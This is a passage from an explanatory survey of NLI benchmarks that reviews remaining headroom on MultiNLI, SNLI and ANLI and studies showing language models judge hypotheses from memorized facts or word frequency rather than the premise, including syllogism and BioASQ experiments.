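NLI benchmarks were still useful for comparing models in 2024. Across the three sizes of Llama 3.1 and within the Mistral family, larger models nearly always beat smaller ones. When Madaan and colleagues tested their own two models during training, the 70-billion-parameter model soon scored higher, while the smaller one stayed at chance on SNLI, MultiNLI and HANS. These differences may not reflect inference alone, though, since a better model could also be better at using shortcuts.

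### How much room is left

Models have little room left to improve on MultiNLI. Human annotators scored about 92% in an earlier study, Sinha and colleagues' fine-tuned RoBERTa reached 90.6%, and OLMo 3 32B got 89.3% with no examples in the prompt. People would probably also disagree about many of the pairs that models still get wrong.

The same is largely true of SNLI, where the best fine-tuned model scores 93.1%, above the 89.0% of an individual annotator. Recent figures for prompted models come mostly from small, older ones. *Semantic Abstraction for Natural Language Inference* (Torres-Moreno and Hermosillo-Valadez, 2026) tested six of these on balanced samples of 600 SNLI pairs. Without extra help, their accuracy ranged from 61.5% for Llama 3.2 to 87.4% for the medium version of Phi-3.

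ANLI leaves models more room to improve, although they have already improved a great deal on it. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) reported that every version of GPT-3 except the largest performed at chance, even with solved examples in the prompt. On the third round, the largest closed almost half the gap between chance and the best result at the time. In 2024, the best model Madaan and colleagues tested still scored below 70% on that round.

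In the 2026 experiments by Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, Grok scored highest, averaging 77.9% over the three rounds, followed by Qwen at 75.2%. The third round remains the hardest for smaller open models. In November 2026, Perez, Gabín and Parapar tested six of these models with and without solved examples in *The ROI of Small Examples*, reporting macro-F1 scores.

| Model | No examples | Best result with examples |
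|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 60.0% | 66.8% |
| Qwen 3 30B | 60.5% | 64.1% |
| Phi-4 | 61.5% | 63.9% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 47.0% | 53.2% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 46.5% | 51.9% |
| Phi-4-mini | 45.5% | 50.4% |

The last column slightly overstates performance, because Perez and colleagues report the best result from many combinations of number and length of examples. Even so, the best of these models falls 33 points short of a perfect score. Stronger models exist than those tested here, so the best systems probably have less room to improve. How much room they have also depends on how many of ANLI's labels people would dispute, which ChaosNLI doesn't measure because it contains no ANLI pairs.

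## Do language models judge the hypothesis from memory instead of from the premise?

A language model may answer "entailment" because it learned in pretraining that the hypothesis is true, whether or not the premise supports it. This shortcut comes from the model's pretraining data, while annotation artifacts come from how people wrote the benchmark. It also differs from memorizing the benchmark's answers, because the fact alone has to appear in the training data, not the sentence pair.

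A trained hypothesis-only baseline can easily miss the problem, because nothing in the dataset may tell it that New Zealand has geysers.

### Two biases from pretraining

In *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023) gave the first full account of this shortcut, along with a second one based on word frequency. They tested LLaMA-65B, GPT-3.5 and PaLM-540B on sentence pairs from the Levy/Holt dataset in which the entailment holds in one direction only. The sentences in each Levy/Holt pair name the same two things and differ only in the predicate, the words that relate those things.

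| Premise | Hypothesis | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Geysers are common to New Zealand. | Geysers are found in New Zealand. | Entailment |
| Geysers are found in New Zealand. | Geysers are common to New Zealand. | No entailment |
| Whiskey consists chiefly of alcohol. | Whiskey contains alcohol. | Entailment |
| Whiskey contains alcohol. | Whiskey consists chiefly of alcohol. | No entailment |

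Attestation bias is a model's tendency to answer "entailment" when its training text probably states the hypothesis. A model's training text may state that geysers are found in New Zealand but not that they are common there. The model would then get both geyser pairs right without using the premise. McKenna and colleagues asked each model whether the hypothesis by itself was true, false or unknown, and counted it as attested if the model answered "true". They did not search the training data.

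Relative frequency bias is the tendency to answer "entailment" when the premise's predicate is rarer in ordinary text than the hypothesis's. "Contains" is more common than "consists chiefly of", so this bias gives the right answer for both whiskey pairs. It often gives the right answer because general words tend to be more common than specific ones, and a specific statement usually entails a general one, as "she sprints" entails "she runs".

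### Random premises

To separate memory from inference, McKenna and colleagues replaced the premise's predicate with a random one and left the hypothesis unchanged. For example, the premise "George Bush was the Governor of Texas" became "George Bush resided in Texas". The hypothesis, "George Bush is a politician from Texas", is true, but it doesn't follow from the new premise. Every answer of "entailment" in this test counts as an error.

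GPT-3.5 made this error on 41.3% of the hypotheses it classified as true and on 18.8% of the others, a ratio of 2.2. The ratio was 1.9 for LLaMA and 2.0 for PaLM. Both of these models had only been pretrained, which suggests that the bias doesn't come from later training to follow instructions.

Some of these answers were correct, because some random premises happened to entail the hypothesis. The researchers inspected the premises and found that 9.6% did, with another 3.8% undecided. But these accidental entailments could explain GPT-3.5's 22.5-point gap only if they were heavily concentrated among the attested hypotheses.

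The models also seem unlikely to have misunderstood the question. The prompt took the form "If George Bush resided in Texas, then George Bush is a politician from Texas", and in propositional logic such a statement is true whenever its second half is true. But one of the prompt's four solved examples ruled out this reading by labelling "If Google owns YouTube, then Google bought YouTube" as neutral, although Google did buy YouTube. Telling GPT-3.5 to ignore whether the statements were true barely reduced its error rates, which fell to 39.0% and 17.6%, and the ratio between them stayed at 2.2.

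### Replacing the names

If a model recalls facts by the names in a sentence, changing the names should disrupt its answers. McKenna and colleagues changed them in three ways that keep the correct label. For example, "India exports tons of rice" entails "India exports rice". They replaced India and rice with "location X" and "food Y" in one version, with rarely mentioned things (Sloterdijk and oatmeal cookies) in another, and with often mentioned things (Helsinki and Granny Smith apples) in the third.

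The table gives recall, the share of true entailments that the model labelled "entailment".

| Model | Original names | Placeholders | Rare names | Common names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 68.4% | 66.9% | 63.8% | 53.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 92.3% | 75.7% | 66.5% | 55.3% |
| PaLM-540B | 76.2% | 50.8% | 58.7% | 52.4% |

GPT-3.5 missed about 8% of the entailments with the original names and 45% with common replacements. The oddness of the new sentences could explain some of this loss, but all three models did better on sentences about Sloterdijk's oatmeal cookies than on equally odd ones about Helsinki's apples. McKenna and colleagues conclude that the more text about something a model was trained on, the worse it does on new inferences about that thing. A model trained on a lot of text about Helsinki may fail to infer that the city exports apples, even when this follows from the premise.

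Replacing real names with placeholders also let the researchers test the effect of relative predicate frequency without interference from memory. With random premises, LLaMA, GPT-3.5 and PaLM were 1.6, 1.8 and 2.0 times as likely to wrongly answer "entailment" when the hypothesis had the more common predicate. These ratios may be slightly too high, because common predicates are usually general, and a random premise is more likely to entail a general predicate by accident.

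### Pairs whose labels go against the bias

A model that relies on memory will do well when the true hypotheses are also the entailed ones. "Google bought YouTube" entails "Google owns YouTube", which is widely known, so memory gives the right answer. If the premise and hypothesis are swapped, the hypothesis is just as well known but doesn't follow from the premise, so a model relying on memory would wrongly label it as entailed.

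McKenna and colleagues split Levy/Holt by whether attestation gave the right answer. They scored each model on how well its confidence separated entailments from other pairs, on a scale where 0 is random and 100 is perfect.

| Model | Memory helps | Memory misleads | Memory helps, placeholders | Memory misleads, placeholders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 65.5 | 8.1 | 52.1 | 34.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 85.0 | 10.8 | 67.1 | 18.8 |
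| PaLM-540B | 79.1 | 31.5 | 58.1 | 46.6 |

With the original names, LLaMA and GPT-3.5 were close to random on the pairs where remembered facts point to the wrong answer. Dividing the pairs by word frequency made less difference, about 10 points for each model. On the first RTE dataset, whose sentences are more varied, LLaMA scored 25 points lower when remembered facts pointed to the wrong answer, and GPT-3.5 scored 37 points lower, but PaLM scored only 4 points lower.

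The last two columns show that memory can't explain the whole drop. When names were replaced with placeholders, GPT-3.5 classified only two hypotheses as true, yet about two thirds of its gap remained. So the pairs on which relying on memory gives the wrong answer must also be harder for other reasons. One may be that well-known statements tend to have general predicates, so relying on word frequency gives the wrong answer on the same pairs.

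GPT-4 had the same weakness in a smaller test without solved examples. Its F1 score exceeded the best that random guessing could achieve by 14.8 points where memory helped and by 5.6 points where memory misled.

### Has the effect shrunk?

Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Neutralizing Bias in LLM Reasoning using Entailment Graphs*, repeated the random-premise test on four newer models, including a small Llama model trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. One of the two remedies they tried was to have the model analyse the premise, the hypothesis and their relationship before answering.

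The second was to fine-tune the model on 11,000 examples built from news text. A program found pairs of predicates in which one seemed to entail the other, such as "was assassinated in" and "died in", and filled them with random names. One premise is that Steve Jobs was assassinated in London, and the hypothesis is that he died in London. Both statements are false but the inference is valid, so remembered facts don't help the model learn it.

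The table gives the rate of "entailment" answers for attested hypotheses minus the rate for the others, in percentage points.

| Model | Direct answer | Step-by-step reasoning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 26.0 | 15.1 | 7.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 33.0 | 22.6 | 13.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 23.1 | 13.9 | 6.0 |
| Llama 3 70B | 19.2 | 16.0 | 8.3 |

The bias was still clear in models that answered directly. These gaps look similar to GPT-3.5's 22.5 points, but the two studies' figures aren't directly comparable because Cheng and colleagues compared the models at a fixed accuracy of 50%.

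Reasoning reduced the bias in all four models without making them better at the task. On pairs with common replacement names, it lowered their scores by 2 to 4 points, while fine-tuning raised them by 7 to 12. (The scores measure how well a model's confidence ranks the pairs, so they could also fall if reasoning makes a model equally confident about everything.)

Replacing things mentioned in both the premise and the hypothesis also lowered the models' scores on SNLI by 7 to 10 points. For instance, an apple that John gives Mary might become a book in both sentences. Cheng and colleagues suspect that the models had seen SNLI in training. Another possible explanation is that the new sentences describe less typical scenes, which would make them harder even for a model that had never seen the benchmark.

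As a side effect, fine-tuning on the counterfactual examples widened the gap between the models' scores on pairs where word frequency gives the right answer and pairs where it misleads. In *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference*, Cheng, Wang and Steedman (2025) tested the same four models on both kinds of Levy/Holt pairs and found a gap of 8 to 14 points before fine-tuning and 16 to 25 afterwards. The models could learn the frequency rule from the training examples, because the predicates in entailed hypotheses were much more common than those in their premises.

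Cheng, Wang and Steedman say that this fine-tuning weakens a model's ability to reason from common predicates to rare ones. Their scores don't really support this, since performance on pairs where frequency misleads changed by less than three points in either direction. The gap grew mainly because the models improved on pairs where frequency helps, which are a common kind of inference. Mistral, for example, rose from 65.3 to 83.6 on those pairs and from 57.2 to 58.8 on the misleading ones.

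The frequency cue is weak in MultiNLI. Predicates in its entailed hypotheses are only about 5% more common than those in the premises, while in Levy/Holt they are more than twice as common. The cue therefore probably contributes little to high MultiNLI scores.

In *Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2024) tried to exploit attestation bias instead of removing it. Their system has a language model rewrite the premise into several attested alternatives, asks about entailment for each, and combines the answers. For example, to judge whether governors are politicians, the system could ask about several real governors instead of just one.

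### Plausible conclusions in formal logic

More recent models show a similar bias on syllogisms, arguments in which a conclusion is supposed to follow from two premises by form alone. For example, the argument from "All canines are cats" and "All canines are dogs" to "Some dogs are cats" is valid, assuming that canines exist, even though its conclusion is false.

Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, tested ten models on such arguments. Answering directly, Qwen2.5-32B recognised every valid argument with a true conclusion but only 61% of those with a false one. For invalid arguments, it did better when the conclusion was false (98%) than when it was true (68%). The average of these two differences, called the content effect, is

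½ × [(100 − 60.9) + (98.0 − 67.5)] ≈ 34.8 points.

With step-by-step reasoning, the effect fell to 9.6 points. In Qwen3-14B, a model trained to reason at length, it fell from 21.3 to 1.4 points, and accuracy rose from 86.5% to 96.7%. Unlike in the random-premise experiments, reasoning made these models less biased and more accurate.

Bertolazzi and colleagues also averaged a model's internal activity when it judged arguments valid and subtracted the average when it judged them invalid, which gives a direction for validity. They found a direction for truth in the same way, and the two were similar. Adding the truth direction while the model judged an argument could change its answer from invalid to valid. Separating the two directions reduced the bias and improved accuracy.

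A 2026 competition on this problem used 960 syllogisms, divided evenly by validity and plausibility. According to *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026), the score was accuracy / (1 + ln(1 + content effect)), so even a small bias lowered it sharply. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small Qwen model on syllogisms that used placeholders instead of real things. The model reached 96.34% accuracy, but a remaining content effect of 2.15 points reduced its score to 44.86.

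Fu, He and colleagues (2026) achieved a perfect score of 100. Their system translates each argument into symbols and looks it up in a table of the 24 valid forms, so the language model never judges whether the conclusion follows. This wouldn't work for most NLI pairs, because they rely on facts that a table of logical forms doesn't contain, such as that governors are politicians.

The bias is much smaller when a model reasons before answering, at least on formal arguments, but it persists in models that answer directly. The random-premise results above come from models much weaker than the best ones of late 2026. The new pairs by Talman and Chatzikyriakidis are somewhat reassuring because the models did well on hypotheses they could hardly have known to be true. But those pairs don't test what a model does when its knowledge would lead it to the wrong label.

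### Medical questions without the evidence

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis also show how much a model can answer from its own knowledge when the wording gives few clues. They used 1,519 yes/no questions from BioASQ, a biomedical benchmark that supplies evidence passages with each question. The question serves as the hypothesis and the evidence as the premise.

A simple classifier trained on the questions alone scored 64.5% on the three most recent test sets, slightly below the 64.9% from always giving the most frequent answer. The language models still kept most of their performance without the evidence. The table gives the share of above-chance performance they kept. It uses AUC, which measures how well a model's scores rank the "yes" questions above the "no" questions, because the models tended to answer "yes" when the evidence was damaged or missing.

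| Model | MultiNLI, hypothesis only | BioASQ, question only |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 26% | 83% |
| OLMo 3 32B | 51% | 77% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 41% | 64% |
| GPT-4o | 27% | 89% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 29% | 88% |

A model needs the evidence on BioASQ much less than it needs the premise on MultiNLI, even though the usual hypothesis-only test would suggest that BioASQ has far fewer shortcuts. The evidence raises GPT-4o's AUC by only five points, so the benchmark can hardly show whether GPT-4o reads the passages.

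Biomedical knowledge is the most likely explanation, but others are possible. The classifier did somewhat better on the older questions, so those may contain some clues. The models might also have seen the questions and answers in training. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis found no sign of this, but they had too few recent yes/no questions to compare the years, so they used questions with other kinds of answers instead.

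### When answering from knowledge is a fault

Someone who asks a medical question usually wants the true answer, so if the supplied passage is irrelevant but the model can answer correctly from memory, doing so is helpful. Relying on memory is a fault when the user wants to know what a particular text supports. McKenna and colleagues give the example of a program that answers questions from a legal document or a company's HR rulebook. Such a program might describe rules that are common elsewhere but absent from this rulebook, and an employee couldn't tell from the answer alone.

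The task in an NLI benchmark is to judge whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, so a model should not get credit for having memorized that George Bush is a politician from Texas. It does need to use the fact that governors are politicians, which is part of what the words mean. Replacing the names helps separate memorized facts from word meanings, because it makes the fact about Bush useless but leaves the meaning of "governor" unchanged.

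Some questions require a model to set aside one fact while using others. To say which country the Eiffel Tower would be in if it stood in Rome, a model must ignore the tower's real location but remember that Rome is in Italy. A model trained to ignore everything it knows would fail on such questions. *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) found that leading models of the time could also struggle with them, and that simple fine-tuning did not always fix this.
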